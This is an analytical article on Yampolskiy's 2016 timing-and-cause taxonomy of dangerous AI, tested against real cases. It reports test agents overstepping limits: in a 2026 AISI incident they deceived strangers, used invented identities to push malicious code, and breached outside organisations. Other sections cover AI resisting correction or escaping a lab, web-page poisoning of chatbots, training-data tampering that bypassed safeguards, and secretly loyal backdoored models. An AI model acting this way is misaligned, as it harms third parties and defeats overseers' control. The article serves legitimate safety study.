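# The 2016 timing-and-cause taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI

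## The 2016 table and the question it answers

The taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI sorts the ways an artificial intelligence system can become dangerous by when the system acquired its dangerous property and what caused it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set it out in a six-page workshop paper, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016). Its table crosses two stages with four causes, giving eight boxes lettered a to h. The AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks drawn from published frameworks, later used the taxonomy as the starting point for its causal classification.

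### The paper and its starting point

Yampolskiy put the paper online as a preprint in November 2015, so some later works cite it under that year. It appeared in the proceedings of the second International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society, held in Phoenix, Arizona, on February 12 and 13, 2016, as part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

The paper's question is "How did AI become hazardous?" Yampolskiy thinks the usual route in films and novels, in which a machine becomes self-aware, rebels and decides to destroy humanity, is probably the least likely. He also thinks the question matters in practice, because people who have to handle a dangerous system need to know how it became dangerous. A medical system that harms patients because a hacker tampered with it may look the same to hospital staff as one that harms patients because its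 designers chose a bad objective, but the two need very different repairs.

The word "hazardous" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), a typology of the harms that information can do. Bostrom defined an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer-related risk in which the threat comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication, rather than from the actuators (motors, weapons and other physical devices) that it can use at the start. The program might gain access to others later. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers might still talk or hack its way out, and then persuade people to act for it or take control of robots. A "robot hazard", by contrast, comes largely from a machine's physical capabilities. His example was an autonomous vehicle that carries explosive missiles and can launch on its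 own initiative.

Yampolskiy quotes this definition but applies the term much more broadly. His main examples of AI made dangerous on purpose include military drones and robot soldiers, although much of their threat lies in their weapons. Bostrom thought that an AI would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat through its own ingenuity, but Yampolskiy includes a program that mishears a spoken command, and he treats job losses from automation as a mild danger. Bostrom also kept separate headings for information systems that malfunction and for systems that work to specification but serve a harmful purpose, whereas Yampolskiy puts malfunction and misuse in the same table as everything else. "Dangerous AI" in the 2016 table is therefore best read as any AI system that could do harm by any means.

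### The eight boxes

| Stage at which the system becomes dangerous | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a | c | e | g |
| Post-deployment | b | d | f | h |

Yampolskiy defines internal causes as self-modifications that originate in the system itself. He gives no general definition of external causes but divides them into three types. "On purpose" covers deliberate actions. "By mistake" covers side effects of poor design, though his examples extend it to errors in use, such as a badly thought-out order. "Environment" covers miscellaneous cases related to the system's surroundings.

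The rows show when the system acquires the bad property, which may be long before anyone gets hurt. Yampolskiy does not define deployment, and he concedes that problems can enter at both stages. The boxes are as follows, each with one of his examples.

- a (on purpose, pre-deployment): Someone builds the system to do harm or sabotages it during development; a tester with access to the code might alter it to make it unsafe.
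- b (on purpose, post-deployment): Someone turns a working system to harm, as when a hacker flips a sign in the score that a cancer-curing program tries to raise, and it sets about maximizing cases of cancer.
- c (by mistake, pre-deployment): The designers build in a flaw without meaning to, for example by basing an AI on the uploaded brain of an unvetted person, whose greed and envy then grow with the machine's power.
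- d (by mistake, post-deployment): An undetected flaw or a careless command does damage in use, as when a system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach".
- e (environment, pre-deployment): People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from an extraterrestrial civilization.
- f (environment, post-deployment): A physical fault changes the running system; a cosmic ray might flip the one bit responsible for its friendliness.
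- g (independently, pre-deployment): A "seed" AI, which its developers are growing toward superintelligence through repeated self-improvement, becomes independent and pursues goals of its own.
- h (independently, post-deployment): An advanced self-improving AI changes itself for the worse, perhaps by removing the friendliness mechanisms its makers added, on the ground that reason does not require them.

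### What earlier lists sorted by

Yampolskiy names two predecessors. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, considered what a vastly capable autonomous AI would do under each of eleven "meta-rules" (top-level goals) and tried to rank them from least to most risky. The list starts with preserving and spreading life and culture, though an AI devoted to life in general might still decimate humanity to heal the Earth's biosphere. It ends with maximizing capital, which Özkural thought could lead an AI to wage wars and subvert governments.

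A list of goals doesn't show how a system came to have its goal. If an AI is ruthlessly maximizing capital, a criminal may have ordered it to, a programmer may have written a profit target too crudely, or a thief may have rewritten the goal of a system already in use. Özkural's list has one entry for all three cases, while Yampolskiy's table puts them in separate boxes (a, c and b, respectively). Özkural did not believe that a misprogrammed AI posed an existential risk, because he thought the argument for it depended on too many unlikely steps. He held that people should worry about those who will use robots for evil deeds. Yampolskiy takes both evil deeds and design errors seriously.

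The other predecessor is Alexey Turchin, who charted possible failures of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Turchin (2015) published the chart on the forum LessWrong as *A map AGI failures modes and levels*, and the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, carried a nearly identical text. It covers only failures that end in human extinction, arranged by the AI's level of development. Some could happen before the AI starts to improve itself, though Turchin thought this unlikely. Others happen during its "takeoff", the period of rapid growth in which it breaks out of confinement. A third group comes after it has taken over the world and begun to pursue its goals there. Turchin also included cases in which a very advanced AI halts for technical or "philosophical" reasons.

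Turchin's map does include a question about origins, which is whether an AI first starts improving itself or first acquires malicious goals. He thought it logical that the goals would go bad first. People would then have a short period to protect themselves, while the AI had bad goals but could not yet hide them well. He credited this argument to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. But he saw a difficulty, because many goals are harmless on a small scale and lethal on a large one. A thousand paperclips are good, for example, but 10 to the power of 30 are an existential risk. In such cases the goal doesn't turn bad at any particular moment, and only the AI's reach changes. Turchin's stages are therefore based on what an AI can do, while Yampolskiy's rows follow a product from development to release, so their answers to "when" can differ.

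Outside these two lists, most AI safety research assumed that AI would become dangerous because somebody had designed it badly. Yampolskiy described the field this way in 2016, and a later history supports him. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes the work that led up to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as concerned mainly with the difficulty of specifying goals accurately and of predicting what a superintelligent system would do. The standard illustration was an AI tasked with maximizing paperclip production, which converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Nobody in that story is malicious or tampers with the machine, so it illustrates only box c of the eight in the 2016 table.

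Yampolskiy claims that, to the best of his knowledge, his paper is the first attempt to systematically classify the types of pathways that lead to malevolent AI. The claim is fair if it is limited to pathways, because lists of AI failures already existed. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger point to a humorous but frightening table of ways that friendly AI could fail, drawn up by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2003.

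Computer security researchers, however, had already classified flaws by both cause and timing. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 actual flaws. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later taxonomy of software security errors, it classified flaws by genesis (how the problem entered the system), by time (development, maintenance or operation) and by location. Genesis could be intentional or inadvertent, which comes close to Yampolskiy's "on purpose" and "by mistake". The 1994 taxonomy also divided intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious ones, a distinction that Yampolskiy does not draw.

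The 2016 table mainly adds a last column to that older pattern. Dividing causes into intentional and inadvertent leaves no separate class for a program that rewrites itself into something worse. But the table is less grounded in real cases, since Landwehr and colleagues supported their categories with a file of real flaws, while most of Yampolskiy's examples had not happened.

### Sorting a case

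A prank from early 2026 makes a convenient test. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described it to Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain had heard that a single web page could change AI tools' answers, so he published an article on his little-visited website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his results as fact.

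The public was already using both systems when they acquired the false belief, so the stage is post-deployment. Germain caused this deliberately, so the column is "on purpose" and the case goes into box b. It closely fits Yampolskiy's text for that box, which mentions someone who lies to an AI and purposefully supplies it with incorrect information.

Small changes to the story would put the case in a different box. If Germain had planted the article in the training data of a chatbot still in development, the case would belong in box a. Google's AI summaries once advised people to mix glue into pizza cheese to keep it from sliding off. Germain attributes this to a product that was "pretty broken" when Google released it and that pulled in bad material from all over the internet. Since his account involves no deliberate deception, the cause is a mistake, and the case belongs in box d, or in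 box c if one dates the problem to the design.

Classifying a case takes some judgment even when the facts are clear. Germain also says that the companies released their tools without basic safety checks and that everyone he interviewed found the manipulation predictable. Someone who gives that more weight could say that the hot dog article only exposed a design error, and classify the case as "by mistake". Yampolskiy admits that most problems could go into several categories, and says that he put each where it is most likely to occur. That is a reasonable way to write a list, but it won't settle a disagreement about which category a particular case belongs in.

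The boxes also don't show how likely the pathways in them are. When Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at *Business Insider*, tried to take the hot dog title from Germain with an article of her own, the AI kept naming him champion. Both attempts used the same pathway, but only his succeeded. Yampolskiy mentions probability in passing. For example, he calls a fatal bit flip statistically very unlikely and self-improvement from a seed one of the most likely approaches to creating superintelligence. But he gives no estimates and no common scale for comparing the boxes.

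The table also doesn't distinguish cases by severity. Germain found AI tools repeating claims from a company's fake study about a medical product, which could hurt someone in a way that his hot dog example could not. Yampolskiy's examples for box b include hackers who take over a military killer robot. All three cases fall in the same box. Yampolskiy calls the paper "essentially a classified list" of ways an AI system could become a safety problem and refers readers who want solutions to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey he wrote with Kaj Sotala.

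Yampolskiy's table gives no severities for the pathways, but he still ranks them. He argues that AI that people deliberately make malevolent is the most important problem in AI safety, because it is both the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. This ranking has to rest on a separate argument about what a malicious designer can build.

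## Before or after deployment

The hot dog prank was easy to place in a row because the deception, the false belief and the wrong answers all came after release. In other cases, these events can be years apart. Suppose someone posts false advice about drug doses on a health forum. Two years later, a company trains a medical chatbot on the forum's pages and releases it. A year after that, a patient follows the advice and falls ill. The poster acted before the chatbot existed, the chatbot became dangerous during training, and the harm came after release.

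Yampolskiy describes his two stages as those at which a system "can acquire its undesirable properties". By that criterion, the date of training matters, so the chatbot belongs in the pre-deployment row. But in the previous sentence, he says the table sorts systems by the stage at which they "became dangerous", which could be a different date. For example, an AI with terrible goals and no connection to the outside world has an undesirable property but doesn't yet endanger anyone. His examples don't consistently follow either criterion, and several seem to be classified by when the harm occurred.

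### Design faults that surface in use

Box d, for mistakes after deployment, has the clearest examples of faults that began before it. Yampolskiy writes there that a deployed system "may still contain" undetected bugs, design mistakes, misaligned goals and poorly developed capabilities. Box c, for mistakes before deployment, lists much the same faults, including bugs in the source code and goals that don't match human values. The same bug can therefore go in box c or box d, depending on whether one dates it from when a programmer wrote it or from when it did damage.

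Other examples in box d have the same problem. Yampolskiy imagines an interface that reads users' thoughts so that they don't have to give commands, and that then carries out a subconscious desire or a nightmare. The harm happens after release, but the designers had already decided that the machine should act on whatever it read. He also mentions "Tool AI", meaning systems built only to answer questions in some domain, which might try to get more computing resources by any means. A tool with that tendency probably already had it when it was released.

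If the table went strictly by when the system acquired the property, box d would be smaller but not empty. It would still include careless commands, since a user's order can give a sound system a harmful task, and systems that gradually become too complex or unpredictable to manage as they change in use.

Yampolskiy dates one case in box c by when the fault began rather than when it causes trouble. Designers may fail to make a system cooperative, so that it resists when maintainers later try to correct it or shut it down. The problem appears only after deployment, but he files it under design. He therefore treats an uncooperative system as a pre-deployment danger and an undetected bug as a post-deployment one, although the designers built in both faults and the trouble from both came later.

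The date a system acquired a dangerous property is better to keep than the date of the harm, which mostly reflects when somebody noticed the problem. The people who have to repair the system can use the acquisition date to work out where to look.

### A system that nobody meant to deploy

The last example in box b, for deliberate acts after deployment, is an unsafe AI that its makers keep in a secure laboratory for testing and never intend to deploy. Hackers or campaigners for machine rights help it escape, perhaps because they sincerely believe that all intelligent beings should be free. The AI was already unsafe when they arrived, so if timing means when an AI becomes unsafe, the example belongs in the pre-deployment row. And since its makers never deployed it, it is hard to see how anything in its history could come after deployment.

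The placement could be defended by treating the AI's ability to reach the public as the dangerous property, since Yampolskiy writes that the escape results in an unsafe AI "capable of affecting the real world". The people who freed the system would then have given it that property, and the escape would count as a kind of deployment. Undetected bugs would also belong in box d, because most bugs can't hurt the public until release. But systems in development usually can't reach the public either, so the pre-deployment row would lose most of its contents, including the tester who secretly makes the code unsafe.

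### Self-improving systems

In the last column, Yampolskiy calls the difference between pre- and post-deployment "very blurry" for self-improving AI and suggests that it might make more sense to separate the time before the system reaches advanced capabilities ("human+ intelligence") from the time after. The difference is probably blurry because a system that keeps rewriting itself has no finished version to release, unlike ordinary software, which stays the same between updates.

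Box h therefore covers the dangers of a superhuman system, whether or not anyone has released it. The row labels refer to release in three columns and to ability in the fourth. A simple customer-service program that rewrote its own rules while serving the public would be post-deployment by the label but would fall before the capability line. A superintelligence that never left the laboratory would be pre-deployment but past the capability line. That line is closer to Turchin's stages, but it is hard to date, because a system may overtake people at mathematics long before it can run a business, and Yampolskiy doesn't specify which abilities count.

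### What counts as deployment

For every other column, the rows depend on the word "deployment", which Yampolskiy leaves undefined. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, kept his two stages and added a category for risks that span both or have no clear date. They call a risk post-deployment if it "occurs after the AI model has been trained and deployed". This definition classifies a risk by when it occurs, not by when the system acquired a property, and it doesn't explain "deployed". The team found that term undefined and took it to mean use by end users, rather than by developers alone. They also cautioned that continual retraining makes the boundary hard to draw.

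Suppose a company retrains its chatbot every month, and the June version starts to encourage users' delusions. The fault arose after deployment if the "system" is the product that people have been using all year, but before deployment, during training, if each version is a separate system. The maintenance class in Landwehr and colleagues' taxonomy would fit this case. The 2016 table has no equivalent row, though one would help classify frequently updated models.

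The boundary is just as unclear before release, because AI companies first use new models internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, calls this "internal deployment", meaning that a provider develops a model or system and makes it available for use within its own organization. The model may help staff in the legal or personnel department, or it may do research with a good deal of autonomy. Some models are later sold, and others may only ever be used internally. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did. If the model had acquired a dangerous property in the third month, that would have happened before deployment on the end-user reading, but after deployment in Pistillo's sense.

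Government researchers also use "deployment" in the broader sense, which can include models that have not been released. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes these models as "deployed as coding assistants within an AI lab", although one was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

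The choice of meaning matters most when companies use their best internal models to design and train the next ones, which Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning. If such a model introduces a flaw into its successor's training code, the successor acquires the flaw before any kind of deployment, but the older model is already in use by then. The same event therefore goes in different rows depending on which of the two systems one is classifying.

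The end-user reading is simple to apply because a public release has a date, but it puts a model that does real work with access to a company's code in the same class as one that has barely finished training. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. For a table about how systems become dangerous, it seems better to count a model as deployed once anyone, including its developer's staff, relies on it for real work.

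### The July 2026 test incident

Even that rule leaves it unclear how to classify testing, as an incident at AISI shows. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, 2026. AISI had been comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents attempt hacking challenges. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, an agent had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations on the internet.

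AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

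Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did so because they kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. But this explains only part of the behavior, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. No agent escaped from its test environment; AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

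If the dangerous property was a readiness to deceive strangers to complete a task, the models probably acquired most of it in training, which puts the case in the pre-deployment row. AISI also attributed part of the problem to the model in the title of its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. But AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the behavior to some degree. An equally deceptive model could not have contacted a maintainer without an internet connection.

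If the open connection and the missing filters count as part of the dangerous property, the row depends on whether the models were already deployed when AISI set up the test. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by then, but customers could not buy the configuration AISI tested. The end-user reading doesn't settle the matter, because AISI's testers were neither end users nor the developers. AISI writes of systems deployed "internally in AI labs, to trusted partners, and also to the public" and describes itself as a trusted testing partner, so the models were arguably deployed to AISI. But elsewhere in the same report, it describes its job as finding risks before they reach the public.

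Pre-deployment is probably the better answer, since the readiness to deceive came mainly from training and nobody had put the tested configuration to ordinary use. But Yampolskiy's own precedent supports post-deployment, because he put unsafe AI that gets out of a laboratory in box b, and the agents in AISI's test could also affect the real world.

### The European research exemption

In the European Union, a similar boundary helps decide whether the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, applies. Two other incidents from the summer of 2026 started the dispute. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts the first. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model had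 done it during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's later technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), attributes the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that only OpenAI's staff could use. In the second incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' tests outside the law's scope. Pistillo gives a further argument for that view. For general-purpose models, the Act names only placing on the market as the trigger, and its definition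 of such models excludes those used for research or prototyping before that point. A model that never leaves the company seems to be the clearest example of an excluded model.

The other side can argue that internal use already counts as placing a model on the market. A passage in the Act's preamble treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo infers that most internal deployment falls under the Act, because a company has to give a model tools and permissions to get real work from it, and doing so makes the model part of a system. The European Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use such as the two companies' testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident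 separately.

This argument fits internal work better than tests. The definition of putting into service refers to use for the system's "intended purpose", and a company that evaluates an agent's hacking skills isn't obviously using it for that purpose. Pistillo himself treats research and testing before internal deployment as outside the Act. He also notes that it is unclear how courts and regulators will interpret "in the Union", which matters if a company runs its tests outside the EU.

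The rule on real-world testing may not help much either. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, which describes a planned trial. When an agent breaks out of a test that its developer thought was contained, the developer ends up testing in real-world conditions without having planned to. AISI's test would be a somewhat easier case, since the testers had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, but the European inquiries don't concern it.

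A more promising argument doesn't depend on whether a test counts as a deployment. Once the Act covers a model that poses systemic risks, the provider must assess and reduce those risks over the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. Pistillo treats this duty as separate from the question of internal deployment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument seems fairly strong for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed it on the European market, because the exemption applies only to activity before that point. It is weaker for the research model, which played the larger part in the incidents.

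Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly. Borrowing from EU chemicals law, he suggests looking at the scale and purpose of the research. A model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study it under controlled conditions, would probably qualify, but a model that helps a company build its next product would not.

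Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need updating if the testing exemption turned out to cover models that break out of their tests. He thinks case-by-case assessment doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He also thinks the risk arises with a model's "technological availability", not when the public gets access to it, which would make deployment the wrong place to draw the line. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who co-wrote the AI Risk Repository, thinks nobody can read the existing Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that gets out into the real world.

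Reporting duties raise the same worry. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for advanced models.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave it documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests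 for information and was still assessing the companies' answers.

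## Danger made on purpose and danger by mistake

Records can show when a fault entered a system without showing whether anyone intended it. An edit to a program's scoring code could be an attack, a slip or an unannounced security test, and the code would look the same in each case. To classify the fault as "on purpose" or "by mistake", an investigator has to find out what the person who made the edit was trying to do.

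### One reversed sign, three causes

Developers often train an AI system by giving it a score to maximize. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, the system searches just as effectively for the outcomes its developers most wanted to avoid. Yampolskiy imagined a hacker doing this to a cancer-curing program already in use, so the example belongs in box b. Three years later, a bug at OpenAI caused much the same thing.

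Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to predict a reward for any text. Training then pushed the language model toward higher rewards while a penalty kept it close to its original version, so that its writing stayed natural. For a variant of the task with a known reward, the team wrote the ideal result as a formula:

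π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the opening passage and y a possible continuation. The original model gives that continuation probability ρ, the trained model gives it probability π, and r is its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and two continuations, with rewards of 2 and −2, are equally likely under the original model. After ideal training, the good continuation is e^4, or about 55, times as likely as the bad one. A minus sign in front of r reverses this, making the bad one about 55 times as likely.

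Someone reorganizing the code accidentally reversed the reward's sign. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model therefore still wrote natural language but was trained toward the lowest possible reward. The instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any rater stop the run.

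The case belongs in box c, for mistakes before deployment. An investigator could easily have suspected sabotage, though, because the bug flipped two signs in exactly the way needed to produce fluent text that was as bad as possible. A harmful result that looks designed is therefore weak evidence that somebody intended it.

Drug researchers deliberately made drug discovery software dangerous as a demonstration. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the organizers of a Swiss arms control conference invited a company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to explain how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. The researchers said they had never considered this before. To prepare, they took software that penalized toxicity and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 molecules, including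 a nerve agent so lethal that a few salt-sized grains can kill a person.

The software only predicted that the molecules were toxic, and nobody made or tested them, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. King's College London's description of them as "highly toxic" is too strong for most. The reviewers think the demonstration showed how easily people can redirect such software, by changing little more than a sign.

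If the company was already using the software for real work, this case goes in box b with the imagined hacker, because the change was deliberate and came after deployment. The hacker wants to hurt patients, though, while the company wanted to warn its industry. The same reversal would belong in box a if a resentful programmer made it before release, and in box d if an operator caused it by mistyping a setting after release.

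In every version, the first repair is to put the sign back. After an attack, the staff also have to look for anything else the intruder altered and find out how he got in, whereas after a slip they mainly need better tests and perhaps a way for people to stop a bad run.

### Two intentions under one heading

Yampolskiy's text for box a starts with malicious software. Viruses, spyware and worms already do harm with very little intelligence, and he expects disastrous consequences if their makers can give them real AI. He then discusses weapons, including robot soldiers, drones and programs that break into networks to disrupt infrastructure. Military robots and drones in 2016 left the decision to kill to a person, but he regards this as a logistical limitation that armed forces could remove at any time.

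People can also make AI dangerous through sabotage or crime. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access might make a system unsafe during development. Outside hackers might modify or steal the source code, and someone might deliberately train the system on unsafe data. Criminals might build AI to break the law on their behalf and shield them from responsibility. Yampolskiy cites a program that bought illegal content from hidden internet sites, and he expects later programs to run illegal markets, trade on inside information and cheat on taxes.

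Box b covers what people might do to a system, or with it, after release. They might lie to it or order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy thinks off-the-shelf AI that needs only a goal from its buyer would make this much easier. They might also hack the system or infect it with an ordinary computer virus or a "cognitive" one, which would affect it the way a cult's ideas affect people. An extortionist might threaten the system, or someone it cares about, to make it obey. The last entry is outsiders helping an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory.

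These two boxes include both people who want to make a system dangerous and people who want to use a sound system to do harm. One way to tell them apart is by whether the system remains dangerous after the culprit leaves. If a hacker reverses the sign in a medical program, it will keep harming the patients of honest doctors until someone repairs it. But a sound program is unchanged for the next user after a criminal orders it to plan a fraud.

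To stop the hacker, a company has to protect its code and training data and check that nobody has altered them. These measures don't stop the criminal, who can use an unaltered system for fraud, so the company also has to control who may use the system and which requests it will refuse.

A security researcher's 2025 attack on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows the first intention, at least as a demonstration. According to *AI Integrity*, a report on AI model tampering from the policy institute IAPS, he planted malicious text in public code repositories that the model's developers used for training, which let users get around the model's safeguards. The tampering happened during training, so the case fits box a, where Yampolskiy mentions deliberately unsafe training data.

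Germain's hot dog article also made AI systems worse in this sense, because they gave his false answer to other people without further effort from him.

Fraud by impersonation is an example of the second intention. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) sorted real incidents into boxes a to d, including one in which a fraudster obtained about $243,000 by cloning the voice of a British company's chief executive and another in which a fraudster used a fake video to get about $287,000. A voice-cloning program that produces a convincing copy is working properly, so the harm comes from what the fraudster does with the copy.

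Aliman and colleagues put both frauds in box a. That makes sense if the fraudsters built or trained the software for the crime, as in Yampolskiy's examples of criminal AI. If they used an existing program, his text about harmful orders suggests box b. The row would then depend on whether the fraudster was a developer or a customer. That distinction matters little to the victim but a lot to a company that sells such programs.

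### Hidden loyalties

A more recent worry, which combines the two intentions, is that someone might secretly build an AI system to serve a few people while it appears to serve everyone. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that a model has a secret loyalty when someone has "intentionally caused" it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. The system works as intended for that actor, called the principal, but may work against everyone else.

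The agenda describes such loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how broad a range of situations activates the loyalty. A narrow loyalty activates on a trigger chosen in advance, while with a broad one the model continually judges from context whether to act. The second is how much freedom the model has in what it does, from carrying out one action its maker specified to choosing actions using its own judgment. A model that inserts a known flaw whenever its input contains a certain phrase is at the narrow end of both.

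Banerjee's October 2025 post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, is mainly about the broader kind. His example is a model that detects it is running in a US government environment and introduces subtle bugs. He excludes systems that are openly loyal to someone and models that merely drop their restrictions when given a password. The DeepSeek attack probably wouldn't count either, because the weakness IAPS describes let users bypass the safeguards but didn't make the model work for anyone in particular.

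Banerjee also excludes models that become misaligned by accident, which makes intention part of the definition. Intention may be the hardest part to prove. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train experimental secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights, and that audits examining only a model's inputs and outputs miss these loyalties. An auditor who misses a loyalty can't find out who put it there.

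The position paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If an employee trained it to do so, the case belongs in box a. If the model learned the behavior in training without anyone intending it, the case belongs in box c and isn't a secret loyalty by Forethought's and Banerjee's definitions. The position paper's definition is looser and covers any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure, whether or not anyone intended it.

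The looser definition is better for deciding when to investigate, since users get the same slanted answers whether or not anyone intended the bias. But the investigators still have to establish intent. A company that finds an accidental bias can retrain the model with the same staff and procedures. If an executive or an intruder planted the bias, the company can't trust the people or the machines that would do the retraining.

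### What counts as a mistake

Box c covers what Yampolskiy calls the "wrong AI", a system that lacks properties its designers wanted or has behaviors they didn't want, such as a drive for independence or dominance. The cause may be a simple bug, a badly weighted objective or a goal that ignores human safety. He also includes systems that resist correction, AI based on an uploaded human brain, and hybrids of people and computers, which might amplify human flaws along with human intelligence. Another example is a machine taught to respond emotionally, which he thinks would be quite dangerous because emotions affect how rationally a mind works.

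Developers can fail to build what they specified, or they can specify the wrong thing. The 2019 team wanted happy text and accidentally trained a model to avoid it. The makers of an emotional machine might build exactly what they had planned and only later find that it is dangerous. A test against the specification would catch the first mistake but not the second, because the emotional machine would match its specification.

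The mistakes in box d appear once a system is in use. The system may mishear a command or carry out a foolish one too faithfully. It may receive conflicting orders, or its software and hardware may interact badly. Yampolskiy also imagines a system that checks its facts over and over and never finishes its mission, and one that builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal. If a system becomes intelligent enough, it might no longer be able to communicate with people at their level, just as people can't communicate with bacteria.

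In several other examples, the system does its job too well. Artificial lawyers find dangerous loopholes, and artificial accountants bring down the economy. An AI told to protect humanity acts like an overly strict parent and leaves its human "children" no free will. In these cases, it is hard to identify anyone who made a new mistake after release. If anyone did, it was most likely whoever chose the goal, though the choice may have seemed sensible at the time.

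In most of these examples, it is at least clear that nobody wanted the result. Choosing a column is much harder when somebody wanted the result and other people think it was wrong.

### Systems that do what their makers want

Yampolskiy puts one such case in box c. He imagines that the Islamic State correctly designs and implements an AI to enforce Sharia law, and that the West does the same to enforce liberal democracy. Each side may consider the other's system malevolent. He introduces both as systems that work as intended but don't "enjoy universal acceptance as a good product".

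Yampolskiy probably put both systems in the wrong column. He defines "by mistake" as covering the side effects of poor design, but the enforcement is the whole purpose of both systems, and he stipulates that the design is correct. Counting the designers' moral error as a mistake would support his placement, but it would also make a terrorist's killer robot a mistake and leave only acts that the people responsible admit are wrong in the "on purpose" column.

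Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, treat a similar case differently. They discuss Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They acknowledge that the software works exactly as intended but call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful, and they classify that failure as intentional.

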